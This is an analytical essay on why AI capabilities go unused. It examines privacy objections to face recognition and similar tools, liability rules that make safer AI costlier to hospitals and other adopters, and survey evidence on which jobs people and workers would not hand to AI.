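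Governments can also identify people by their faces without Clearview. US immigration agents have an app, Mobile Fortify, that searches official databases of more than 1.2 billion face images. Agents have used those images while detaining suspected undocumented immigrants and American protesters, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

### Meta's smart glasses

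Pesenti wrote in his 2021 notice that face recognition was especially valuable when it ran privately on a person's own device, and that Meta would keep exploring this for future products. The same year, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that technology for identifying someone at a dinner party was "hugely controversial" and needed a public debate, according to IAPP's *Facebook, Google have unreleased biometrics capabilities*.

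In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected Meta's camera glasses to PimEyes and a language model, and used them to identify strangers in public. They kept their code private, but they had built the system from products anyone could buy.

In February 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta planned to add face recognition to the glasses, perhaps within the year. The senators' letter quotes an internal memo that recommended launching in "a dynamic political environment", when the groups likely to attack Meta would be busy with other things. The memo's author evidently saw privacy opposition as an obstacle whose size depended on the launch date. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, asked federal and state authorities to block the plan, and more than 70 organisations urged Meta to drop it. PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App*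 (2026) describes two versions that Meta's engineers reportedly considered. One, much closer to ordinary social norms, would recognise only people already connected to the wearer on Meta's platforms. The other could identify anyone with a public account on a service such as Instagram.

On 4 June, WIRED revealed that code for the feature, called NameTag, was already in the phone app that runs the glasses. The app was on 50 million phones (Constantin, 2026, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*). The feature was not running or sending face data to Meta (Campbell, 2026, *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature*), but EFF's own analysis confirmed that the code could turn faces into biometric signatures. Meta removed the code the next day. The company denied that the timing was related to WIRED's report and said it had made no decision about the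 feature.

If so, Meta has postponed face recognition in its glasses rather than refused it. In August, Cox (2026) reported in *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* on a patent for a system that would identify the guests at a dinner party and assemble a highlight reel of the evening. Companies patent many things they never sell, so this is weak evidence of a plan. The software was still unreleased in September, when two parents and their children sued Meta over it (The A.V. Club, *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*). At the end of October, two senators opened a broader inquiry into allegations that the glasses capture sensitive images of users and bystanders without consent and that Meta trains its AI on those images (Law360, *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks*).

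### Apple's plan to scan photos

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. The phone would reduce each photo to a short code and compare it with codes from child safety organisations. After about 30 matches, Apple's staff would review the matching images and report the account. The basic technique was well established. Google, Facebook and Microsoft already matched photos on their own servers, but Apple planned to do part of the work on the customer's phone.

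More than 90 civil society groups asked Apple to abandon the plan. They and many security researchers feared that governments would order the company to search for other things, such as political images. Apple had put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion per year. Within two weeks, researchers had extracted a version of the matching software from Apple's devices and produced two different images for which it generated the same code. Apple replied that the extracted software wasn't the final version and that a second check on its servers would catch such cases.

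Apple postponed its plan to scan everyone's stored photos in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. It later explained, mostly on principle, that the scanning would give data thieves new ways in and could lead to demands for broader surveillance. It kept a milder feature, in which the phone detects nudity in a child's messages and blurs it without telling Apple. Of the cases in this section, the plan comes closest to a capability that disappeared, although other companies continued to scan photos on their servers.

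Concern for third parties doesn't always favour privacy, because this refusal also harmed some of them. The children in the images never chose Apple's products either, and a woman whose abuse was recorded when she was a child sued Apple in 2024 for abandoning the plan.

### Microsoft's Recall

Recall, which Microsoft announced in May 2024, takes screenshots of a PC every few seconds and lets the user search them in ordinary language. A user can find a chart from last week by describing what they remember of it. Microsoft stressed that the screenshots would never leave the computer.

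The security researcher Kevin Beaumont found that Microsoft's Recall feature stored text from its screenshots in an unencrypted database, where malicious software could read it. The UK's data protection regulator made enquiries. In June 2024 Microsoft made Recall optional, added encryption and required users to prove their identity before searching. It then withdrew the feature from that month's launch for more testing and released it in April 2025.

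People often raise security and privacy objections together, but in Recall's case they are separate. Encryption dealt with much of the security objection, which was about how well Recall performed, but it did not protect the people a user exchanges messages with. If a user's PC photographs a message that her friend set to disappear, the friend loses control of it however securely the PC stores the picture. In May 2025, well after Microsoft had added the encryption, the messaging service Signal set its Windows app to block Recall's pictures by default.

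### Emotion recognition at work and school

Emotion recognition software infers feelings from a face, a voice or other bodily signals, and employers have bought it. The insurer MetLife gave 1,500 call centre workers a program that analysed their voices and prompted them to sound more energetic or empathetic. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the company credited the program with a 13% rise in customer satisfaction. That suggests the prompts were useful, though it doesn't show that the software identified anyone's feelings correctly.

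The European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU AI Act would have required only that people be told when emotion-recognition software was analysing them. The EU's data protection authorities called for a near-total ban, and in 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban the software in workplaces, schools, policing and border control. The final law's ban, which took effect in February 2025, covers only workplaces and education and exempts medical and safety uses.

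Any refusal here came from the legislature, which had mixed reasons. In the Act's preamble, it expressed doubt that the software works, because people show emotions differently across cultures and situations. A 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues had found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry. But the legislature also cited the imbalance of power at work and school, which better software would not correct, and the ban has no exception for accurate systems.

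The software is now used where the ban doesn't apply. The Commission's guidelines allow a call centre to track whether its customers sound angry, but not whether its employees do. A company outside the EU can generally still monitor both.

### Errors and insecurity as rival explanations

One objection is that privacy gets too much credit for these refusals, because several of the systems worked poorly. The Record's *Facebook to drop Face Recognition, will delete templates* (2021) notes that face recognition is less accurate on darker skin and that mistaken matches have led to the arrest of Black people. Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition during the 2020 racial justice protests. The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI, 2020) consulted over 100 experts, who listed accuracy and bias alongside privacy among the risks of police face recognition.

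The reply is strongest against emotion recognition, which may fail the first part of the test for refusal, and against the first version of Recall. It is much weaker against naming strangers. Accuracy matters a great deal to the people police search for, because a wrong match can put an innocent person in a cell. But for a woman whom a stranger photographs on a train, an accurate match is worse than a wrong one. Fewer errors would make the product more attractive to buyers and more harmful to her, so her objection is principle-based.

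### Whether privacy stops deployment

CDEI's experts thought that public distrust was the most fundamental barrier to new uses of AI, partly because companies expect opposition and damage to their reputations. Distrust restrains governments less. In 2025 the UK government announced ten more face recognition vans for police, a use that the experts had classed as hard to achieve.

None of the capabilities in these cases disappeared. The ability to name strangers moved from large companies to small ones, and then to police. Recall returned with better security, and emotion recognition shifted from employees to customers. Well-known cases may exaggerate this pattern, because a company that quietly drops an idea for privacy reasons rarely makes the news. Still, these cases show that privacy objections do not always stop a capability from being used.

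Privacy objections have limited how many people use face search. A determined person can already identify a stranger with PimEyes and a little patience, but the objections have so far kept millions of people from doing it just by looking at someone. In 2023 analysts told Allyn that competition would probably force the big companies to offer face search to the public, as ChatGPT had forced them to release their chatbots. Three years later Meta had the code, the glasses and photos of an enormous number of people, but it still hadn't switched the feature on.

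## Liability and who pays for a machine's mistakes

In several of the privacy cases, companies held back because lawsuits and fines made them pay for harm to other people. Liability for mistakes works similarly, but a hospital may owe very different amounts for the same injury depending on whether a doctor or a machine caused it, so it can lose money by adopting a system that hurts fewer patients.

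### A safer system with a bigger bill

A hypothetical hospital handles 10,000 cases a year and is considering an AI system to make a decision that its clinicians now make. Each error causes $100,000 of harm.

| | Clinicians | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors | 400 | 200 |
| Total harm | $40 million | $20 million |
| Hospital's share of the harm | 10% | 60% |
| Hospital's bill | $4 million | $12 million |

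The AI halves the total harm but raises the hospital's own bill by $8 million, or $800 a case. Unless the AI saves more than $800 a case in other ways, such as staff time, the hospital is better off with its clinicians. If the hospital paid for no more than 20% of the harm from AI errors, its bill would not rise, since 20% of $20 million is the $4 million it pays now.

In the adoption rule, the AI's expected loss eL is $1,200 a case (2% of $60,000), and the $400 that the hospital no longer pays for clinicians' errors counts towards B. If the hospital's share stays at 60%, better accuracy would bring its bill back down to $4 million only if the AI made about 67 errors, a sixth as many as the clinicians.

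The shares are invented, but there are reasons to think that a hospital pays for little of the harm its clinicians do. Many doctors in US hospitals carry their own malpractice insurance, and most injured patients never make a claim. Russell Localio and colleagues estimated from 1984 New York hospital records that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence made a claim. With an AI, there may be no doctor to share the bill, and the software may keep a record of everything it did. Nobody knows whether the real share would then be 60%, 20% or something else, because courts have decided very few such cases. A hospital might lower its share by having a doctor sign off on each decision, but it would then lose much of the saving in staff time.

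### Blame for visible failures

The people who approve a system also have their careers to consider. Suppose clinicians would make 400 errors and the AI would make 200, including 120 that the clinicians would have made anyway. The AI spares 280 patients and harms 80 who would have been fine. Those 80 can blame the executive who replaced a doctor with a machine, while the 280 never learn they were spared. If she rejects the AI, the 280 are injured, but their injuries look like ordinary medical bad luck and nobody asks her about them.

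People have long complained about this uneven blame in drug regulation. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the 1970s, said that he could find no case of Congress investigating the agency's failure to approve a drug, but that the hearings criticising its approvals were too many to count.

The asymmetry is weaker when the forgone benefit is money, because a board can see disappointing profits in the accounts, while hospitals keep no record of the patients whom a different system would have spared. Peck (2026), in *Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI*, describes boards pressing chief executives to get something for their AI spending. She quotes a recruiter who says that some companies are replacing 20 to 30% of their leadership because those people can't adapt, though recruiters profit from such replacements.

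### When detecting a danger creates liability

A system that finds problems can increase a company's liability even if it makes no mistakes. *Safer not to know?* (Alexander, Smith and Ivanek, 2023) considers food companies deciding whether to buy such systems. A farm might want a camera that spots weeds or ripe fruit, but the camera could also reveal faeces on the crop, a sign of dangerous bacteria. The farm would then have to stop production, recall food or take some other expensive step. If it did nothing and people fell ill, their lawyers could show that the farm had known, exposing it to more liability than a farm without the camera.

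Alexander and colleagues argue that a rational company will decline to use the algorithms if the added costs of liability and of fixing the problems they detect exceed the gain in productivity. In such cases, "the better these algorithms work, the more of a risk they may pose". The risk is greatest for early adopters. When courts can't tell how much a company should have known, they tend to go by what companies in its industry customarily know, and the only farm in a county with a camera knows more than is customary.

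The evidence that companies behave this way is weak. The team at the University of California, Davis, and Cornell interviewed 66 people, 45 of them affiliated with the institute that funded the work, and only a few raised the problem. The interviews suggested that lawyers may at times advise clients against the technology, but the researchers couldn't say how much this matters compared with ordinary obstacles such as the cost of digitising paper records. Creasey reports in *Why – so far – AI isn’t being widely used for food safety* that food companies have adopted AI quickly for other purposes but made little use of it for safety. That fits the theory, but it would also fit several others.

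Ignorance may be a poor defence anyway, because in the United States a manufacturer that sells contaminated food is generally liable to the people it poisons whether or not it knew. Choosing not to look mainly helps against accusations of negligence or crime. In *When AI signals risk*, from the Institute of Food Technologists (IFT), an expert on food companies' legal risks would be "very comfortable" defending to a jury a company that had chosen AI to catch its own mistakes. The legal risk arises when the company ignores a warning from the AI. Bill Marler, a lawyer known for food poisoning cases, says in IFT's *Expert Q&A* that AI tools could increase a company's exposure, depending on its place in the chain of distribution.

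### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Medicine has some of the clearest examples of AI that does well in tests but is rarely used. Liability may be one reason, along with payment rules, licensing, doubts about whether the systems work, and patients' preference for human doctors.

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients in steps. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that a program called an orchestrator runs a simulated panel of clinical experts. The system decides what to ask about the patient's history, orders tests based on the answers, and revises its hypotheses as results come in. Most medical AI receives all the symptoms, scans and laboratory results at once, so it does not have to decide what to look for.

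The researchers tested MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases published in *The New England Journal of Medicine* and on a second group closer to what an emergency department usually sees. It diagnosed 83% of the difficult cases correctly, compared with 36% for physicians using textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On the emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. A version designed to save money on tests still scored 81% on the difficult cases, at less than half the estimated cost of comparison systems.

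All the cases were simulations, and the physicians worked alone, although a real doctor with a baffling patient would usually call a specialist. Nobody received treatment, so the study can't show whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston but has not given a start date.

Researchers at that hospital and Harvard Medical School had already tested an OpenAI model on the records of real emergency patients, as Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes. The model matched and often outperformed doctors. In one case it correctly suggested that a history of lupus might explain the patient's condition. But doctors had treated these patients long before the model was given their records, so no one's care depended on its answers.

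Nobody has yet shown that MAI-DxO works on a hospital ward, so a hospital that doesn't use it today isn't turning down a usable tool. Systems that regulators have approved are a better test of how much liability matters.

### Autonomous eye screening

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, which early treatment usually prevents. Several AI systems can examine a photograph of the eye and decide, without a doctor, whether the patient needs a specialist. The FDA authorised the first of them, now called LumineticsCore, in 2018. In a trial with 900 patients, it caught 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and cleared 90.7% of the others.

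Few clinics use AI to screen for diabetic retinopathy. Hutton (2024), in *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy*, describes a study of almost 5 million US patients with diabetes. From 2021 to 2023, their clinics billed for AI screening 3,440 times, enough to reach about 0.09% of the patients. The rate hardly changed, while remote screening in which people read the photographs nearly tripled.

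Liability is a poor explanation for the limited use of autonomous AI screening for diabetic eye disease, because the manufacturer of LumineticsCore, one such system, accepts liability by contract. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes this arrangement as innovative but exceptional. Licensing doesn't explain much either, since the FDA has cleared three such systems, although a clearance may cover only certain cameras. The American Diabetes Association has supported autonomous screening in its standards of care since 2020, according to *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*.

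Payment is a more likely reason. Glance's *Clinicians are under-utilizing this AI-based DR screening system* (2025) gives the average US payment for an AI exam as $40.28 in 2023. That was more than the $29.14 for a photograph that a physician interprets, but the clinic also has to buy a camera and connect it to the clinic's records. If the clinic kept $10 per exam after paying its staff and the vendor, it would need 1,500 exams to pay for a $15,000 camera, which is a lot for a small practice.

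Clinics also have some reason to doubt the systems' accuracy. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports a comparison of eight systems on photographs from England's national screening programme. All eight caught at least 95.8% of cases of the most dangerous form of the disease, but the share of healthy patients they wrongly flagged ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%.

A good system can still help patients a great deal. In a trial with young people, everyone offered AI screening on the spot completed the exam, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist. Clinics that don't offer this screening are probably deterred by low payment or haven't yet fitted it into their routine. Clinics that have looked at the costs and found no gain don't count as refusing it under the four-part test.

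### The Sedasys sedation machine

Johnson & Johnson's Sedasys gave patients the sedative propofol during colonoscopies and similar procedures, adjusting the dose as it monitored their breathing and blood pressure. It was far simpler than today's AI, but it raised the same question of whether a machine could do a specialist's job. Because a nurse or another doctor could run it without an anesthesiologist, it cut the cost of sedation from $2,000 to between $150 and $200, according to Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016). By mid-2015 only four hospitals were using it, Gizmodo Australia reported, and the company withdrew it in March 2016.

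Licensing was a serious obstacle. The FDA rejected the machine in 2010, although its own advisory panel had recommended approval (AORN, *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System*). In May 2013 the FDA approved it, but only for minimal to moderate sedation in fairly healthy adults (FDA, 2013). Most US states also allowed only anesthesiologists to use propofol, according to the 2012 article *Analgesia without sedatives during colonoscopies*.

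Sedasys also raised clinical doubts. *Artificial Intelligence in Anesthesia* notes that it could not provide deep sedation or deal with a blocked airway. In a trial, 5.8% of its patients had adverse events, compared with 8.7% of patients on older sedatives. Doctors and nurses could already give those sedatives without an anesthesiologist, so a hospital that used them would get better sedation from Sedasys but had no anesthesiologist's fee to save. The price comparison is with a different alternative, since Sedasys cost a tenth of the $2,000 charged for sedation with an anesthesiologist. A hospital that had been paying for anesthesiologists would save that fee but might have to sedate its patients more lightly.

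Even then, the hospital might pay for the Sedasys machine while an insurer got the savings, because anesthesiologists in the United States often bill insurers separately.

The American Society of Anesthesiologists campaigned against Sedasys on safety grounds. NCSES's *Case study*, from a US government statistics agency, attributes the failure to a lack of demand, and lists the society's opposition and the small number of permitted procedures as causes. The company said it wanted to concentrate on other devices, according to AORN's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*. Fear of lawsuits may also have contributed, since a hospital that was sued would have to explain to a jury why no anesthesiologist was in the room, but the weak sales can be explained without it.

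### Radiology and drug refills

Radiologists already use a great deal of AI, mostly to mark suspicious areas on a scan or move urgent cases up the queue, but hospitals seldom let it read a scan alone. Payment is one obstacle, because doctors who earn a fee for each review would lose it, as Fooken and colleagues' model showed. Clinical doubt is another, because the AI's accuracy can vary from one hospital to the next. Licensing has also varied by place, and in 2022 a Lithuanian company, Oxipit, won European certification for software that reports on healthy chest X-rays without a radiologist.

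Liability already affects radiologists who merely work alongside AI. In a 2025 experiment in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked people to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI had caught it. The AI's result may therefore become evidence for or against the radiologist, who can protect herself by following up everything the software flags, including false alarms. Real juries hear far more than a short written case and discuss it together, so the exact percentages may not hold in real trials.

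Licensing may largely explain why drug refills never appeared in the Claude data, although the 2023 ratings classed them as feasible for AI. US states reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, so a clinic that let a chatbot decide would be breaking the law however accurate the chatbot was. In January 2026 Utah relaxed its rules for a company called Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, excluding controlled drugs. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, which should settle some of the clinical doubt. Patients pay $4 themselves, so no health insurer has to agree to cover it. Doctronic also took out malpractice insurance for the AI. Liability evidently didn't prevent deployment for low-risk drugs once the state had changed the rules.

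### Agents that spend other people's money

The clearest recent example outside medicine involves AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping on a person's behalf. Peck reports that banks are holding back on major AI projects partly because of hacking and partly because they might have to pay for unwanted purchases a rogue agent makes from a customer's account. Rob Hornby, who helps run the consulting firm AlixPartners, told her that anyone who might be liable further down the chain "is just stopping the activity".

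If a bank earns $1 on each $100 purchase made by an AI agent and has to refund the full price whenever the agent gets it wrong, it loses money once more than one purchase in a hundred goes wrong. Customers might accept a higher error rate in return for not having to order printer ink themselves, but the bank pays for the mistakes.

It is also unclear who would have to pay when an AI agent misunderstands its instructions and, say, buys the wrong sofa. US law limits what a customer can lose to an unauthorised electronic payment, and the bank usually bears the rest. But if a customer gives another person access to her account, that person's payments generally count as authorised until she tells the bank otherwise. These rules make sense for thieves and for trusted relatives, but an agent that makes a mistake doesn't fit either case well.

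Some of this caution may be about performance. If agents are still too easy to hack, or buy the wrong thing too often, a bank that keeps them out is declining an unreliable product. Peck also describes companies that haven't worked out how to reorganise around AI, and Hornby's firm earns money by helping them.

### Insurers' exclusions

Companies normally insure against rare, expensive mistakes, but some insurers have started to exclude AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove claims involving generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover.

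Insurers worry that AI errors will happen all at once. Doctors make different mistakes on different days, but after one bad update, ten thousand clinics that use the same model could all make the same mistake. Insurance works badly when many customers claim at once, because it relies on spreading each loss among customers who aren't claiming.

An exclusion leaves the hospital in the example with the risk of a very bad year as well as the average cost. The hospital might be able to pay $12 million in claims every year but go bankrupt if it had nine years without a claim and then one with $120 million in claims. A cautious board would therefore decline the AI even if it saved more than $800 a case.

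The exclusions are far from universal, and some insurers sell cover specifically for AI failures. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold cover for AI that underperforms, and in 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering cover for chatbot errors. Nobody seems to have counted the companies that gave up a working system because they couldn't insure it, so it's hard to say how much the exclusions matter.

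### Whether liability stops the right systems

Liability is supposed to deter people from using dangerous products, and some AI products are dangerous. A hospital should hesitate to use a tool like Epic's sepsis predictor, which missed two thirds of cases. Exempting AI from liability would remove this useful deterrent as well as the fear that keeps people from using tools that work.

The invented hospital shows how this could go wrong. Suppose a new law cuts its share of the harm from AI errors to 10%, the same share it pays for clinicians' errors, and a vendor offers a cheap, error-prone AI that saves $200 a case. If this AI makes 590 errors, total harm rises by $19 million. The hospital pays only $1.9 million of that and saves $2 million, so it buys the AI.

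The hospital's 10% share of the harm from clinicians' errors contributes as much to the original problem as its 60% share of the harm from the AI's errors. If the hospital had to pay for 30% of the harm from clinicians' errors, it would already owe $12 million, and switching to the safer AI would add nothing to its bill. If it paid for all the harm in both cases, switching would save it $20 million. Alexander and colleagues cite a related proposal by the economists Giuseppe Dari-Mattiacci and Luigi Franzoni, in which courts would relax the standard of care for a new technology that greatly reduces harm and raise it for the old one. The proposal is appealing in theory, but in practice a court would have to know which technology was safer, perhaps before many hospitals had tried the new one.

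Alexander and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the law would show some leniency to companies that use systems to detect danger. They also discuss presuming that a company fell below the standard of care if it chose not to look for danger, so that companies would no longer benefit from ignorance. Their idea of an expiry date, after which an AI's warnings would have no legal value, seems worse. It would encourage companies to install the systems but could deprive people those companies poisoned of the evidence they need.

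### Developers who accept liability

The most common remedy companies have tried is for the developer to accept liability, as the manufacturer of LumineticsCore does. Microsoft and several other AI companies have promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over their models' output, and some carmakers have accepted responsibility for crashes that happen while their cars drive themselves.

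A developer that accepts liability will presumably pass the cost on in its price. In the hospital example, if the developer took on enough of the harm to leave the hospital with a 20% share, it would expect to pay $8 million a year, or $800 a case. The hospital would be no better off on average, though it would know its costs in advance. The arrangement helps mainly because the developer can correct the software. Halving the errors to 100 would save it $4 million a year, whereas a hospital that pays for errors can usually do little about them except stop using the product. A developer can't recover $800 a case in eye screening, where the whole payment is about $40, so the arrangement suits systems that make few errors or whose errors cost little.

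Legislators can also make developers liable whether or not they volunteer. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a directive that treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for injuries from defects, even if the manufacturer took reasonable care. Patients will still have to show that the software was defective, but judges may presume a defect when the technology makes one too hard to prove. Hospitals could then be more willing to use AI tools, but some developers may decide not to sell in Europe because of the risk.

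## Tasks people do not want AI to do

Objections to using AI can be based on performance or on principle. Banks that block AI shopping agents from customers' accounts would presumably let them in if the agents stopped making expensive mistakes, but a churchgoer who wants a human priest may not care how few mistakes a machine makes. Researchers usually separate the two kinds of objection by asking people to imagine an AI system that does a job better than a human, then seeing who still objects.

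### Jobs the public would give to AI

*Performance or Principle*, by Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School (2025), covers almost every occupation in the United States. Friis and Riley surveyed 2,357 adults, using quotas to match the census. Each person rated ten of the 940 occupations, which produced 23,570 ratings.

*Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) describes a survey in which participants read a standard description of a job and said whether AI should fully automate its core tasks, given what AI can do now. They then answered again, imagining that AI could outperform humans at those tasks for much less money. Automation had majority support for 30% of occupations in the first case and 58% in the second.

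Friis and Riley's figures support a more modest claim than their conclusion that resistance to AI is about performance in most occupations. Out of every 100 occupations, 70 lacked majority support for AI at first, and about 28 of those gained it when AI was assumed to do the job better and at lower cost. Support may have risen in the other 42 as well, but it stayed below half.

Few of those 42 count as morally off limits, though. Participants also rated seven statements about each job, including one that machines should never do it, however good AI gets. Friis and Riley averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7, and classed a job as morally repugnant to automate only if the whole 95% confidence interval around its score was above the neutral midpoint of 4. About 12% of occupations qualified. These are some of the highest and lowest scores.

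| High scores | | Low scores | |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

The 23,570 ratings covered 940 occupations, an average of only about 25 per job. If 45% of Americans supported automating a job, a random sample of 25 would still show a majority in favour about three times in ten. The result for any single job is therefore unreliable, and the strict standard for repugnance probably leaves out some jobs that many people would not want automated.

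According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, the jobs people want to keep from AI tend to involve caregiving, emotional labor, public speaking or spiritual leadership. Refusals are most likely in what the paper calls "moral friction zones", where AI is capable but people object to its use, as with school psychologists and fraud examiners. In other jobs, such as cashier and conveyor operator, people would accept more automation than AI can yet deliver.

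The protected jobs also tend to pay more and to employ disproportionate numbers of White people and women. If public opinion did keep AI out of these jobs, it would shield many people who are already well paid. But the public rarely decides where AI is used. In a nursery, for example, the owner and the parents decide whether a machine looks after the children, and their views may differ from those of the average American.

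### Tasks workers would give to AI

Workers know their jobs better than the public does, and they can object to one task without objecting to the rest. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 US workers about 844 computer-based tasks in 104 occupations. Workers first talked about their jobs and how they might use AI. For each task they knew, they considered whether they enjoyed it and whether automation might threaten their jobs, then rated how much they would want an AI system to do the task if it could do all of it, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

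The average answer was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks. When workers rated a task 3 or higher, the reason they chose most often was that automation would free up time for more valuable work. Only 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and only 6% averaged 2 or less.

Shao and colleagues also had 52 AI specialists rate how well current AI agents could do each task. The study's "red light" zone contains tasks that AI could do but workers wanted to keep. Workers' desire to have a task automated correlated only weakly (0.17) with the specialists' rating of AI's ability to do it. Workers were less willing to give up tasks they enjoyed or tasks whose automation might put them out of a job.

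Resistance was strongest in arts, design and media, where only 17.1% of tasks had an average rating above 3. One worker in the field wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious but added, "No content creation." Editing was the only occupation in which workers mostly considered human involvement essential. The specialists thought AI could handle most of the tasks of programmers, proofreaders and travel agents with no human involvement. Because this was their opinion rather than the result of a trial, a red-light task doesn't automatically pass the first part of the test for refusal.

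In the spoken interviews, 28% of workers expressed fears or other negative feelings about using AI. Of these, 45% doubted its accuracy or reliability, 23% feared losing their jobs and 16% said it lacked human qualities. A more accurate and reliable system would ease the doubts about performance but increase the fear of job loss.

Shao and colleagues compared workers' wishes with records of how people used Claude in December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations that most wanted automation accounted for 1.26% of that use. This is a small share for ten of 104 occupations, but some of the ten may employ few people, and programmers were heavy users of Claude from early on. Bick and colleagues also found that companies struggle to tell a user's occupation from a chat. Even if the figure is roughly right, these workers weren't refusing AI, because they wanted it more than anyone else in the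 survey. Their low use looks more like delayed adoption, so low use alone is poor evidence of an objection.

### Algorithm aversion

Even people who care only about performance may reject a machine that performs better. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published five experiments on this tendency, which they called algorithm aversion. In some experiments, participants used application data to predict how well business students would do, and in others they estimated how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model was more accurate on average at both tasks.

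Some participants first saw the model's forecasts and how far off each one was. All participants then chose whether to stake a bonus on the model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more easily than a machine's. In the adoption rule, a visible error raises the decider's estimate of e more when a machine makes it than when a person does.

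The same researchers reported in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The models in these experiments were simple formulas that participants couldn't question, so the results may not fully apply to a chatbot that explains its answer and accepts corrections.

Other experiments found that people preferred a machine's advice. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* describes an analysis of more than 160 earlier studies, with over 80,000 participants, that tried to explain the difference. For each study, coders rated whether people would see AI as more capable than humans at the task, and how much the task called for personal treatment. People tended to favour AI only when it seemed more capable and the task needed no personal treatment.

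People preferred AI forecasts of a product's sales to human ones. They were reluctant to let AI diagnose skin cancer, although it can match or beat doctors at this, because they wanted someone to consider them as individuals. People can also disagree about whether a task is impersonal. A recruiter may see sorting résumés that way, while an applicant may feel that her résumé deserves a human reader.

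### Medical care and moral advice

People who want personal treatment may believe it works better, or they may want it on principle. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge tested this in medicine. They offered business students a free stress assessment and told them that the provider had been right in 82% to 85% of past cases. When the provider was a doctor, 40% signed up, compared with 26% when it was a computer.

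Participants in their other experiments worried that a machine would treat them like an average patient and miss what was unusual about them. Their resistance shrank when the researchers described the AI as tailoring its advice to each patient, or when a doctor made the final decision. Most of this objection therefore seems to be about how well the AI performs. Patients may be less inclined to think their circumstances were ignored after describing their symptoms to a chatbot for half an hour than after seeing a doctor for ten minutes.

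*People are skeptical of AI's role in moral decision-making, study finds* (Shryock, 2025) describes research in which people preferred human moral advisers even when the AI gave identical advice. The AI's lack of human experience bothered them, so better advice would not remove their objection.

People object less to AI checking whether someone has followed a moral rule than to AI making moral decisions. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment with 302 people in which the average preference for AI was 47 among those who considered such checks and 34 among those who considered moral decisions. About a third of the first group mentioned that AI has no ulterior motives, roughly twice the share in the second. Because AI can't take a bribe, it can be a reasonable inspector even for people who don't want its advice on personal decisions.

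### Work labelled as human-made

In 2023 Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues showed people AI-generated pictures and randomly labeled each one as made by a human or an AI. People liked the pictures labeled as human-made more and thought them more beautiful, profound and valuable. Better software couldn't have closed that gap, because only the labels differed.

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported in 2024 that non-expert readers couldn't reliably tell AI poems from those of famous poets, and that readers who weren't told who had written the poems rated the AI ones more highly than the poets'. Telling readers that a poem came from AI lowered its ratings.

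People who don't want AI to do a task may care about more than the quality of the result. Someone who buys a painting may be paying for the years the painter spent learning, or for the thought that another person meant something by it. Riley warns that in some industries "cheaper and faster" can lower a product's value to customers, according to Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* For these customers, using AI reduces B, the benefit, instead of adding a separate cost.

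A preference for human-made work protects that work only if buyers know whether a person or AI made what they are buying. If a gallery can sell a human-made print for $200 and an identical AI print for $80, it could earn up to $120 more on each AI print by being vague about where its prints come from.

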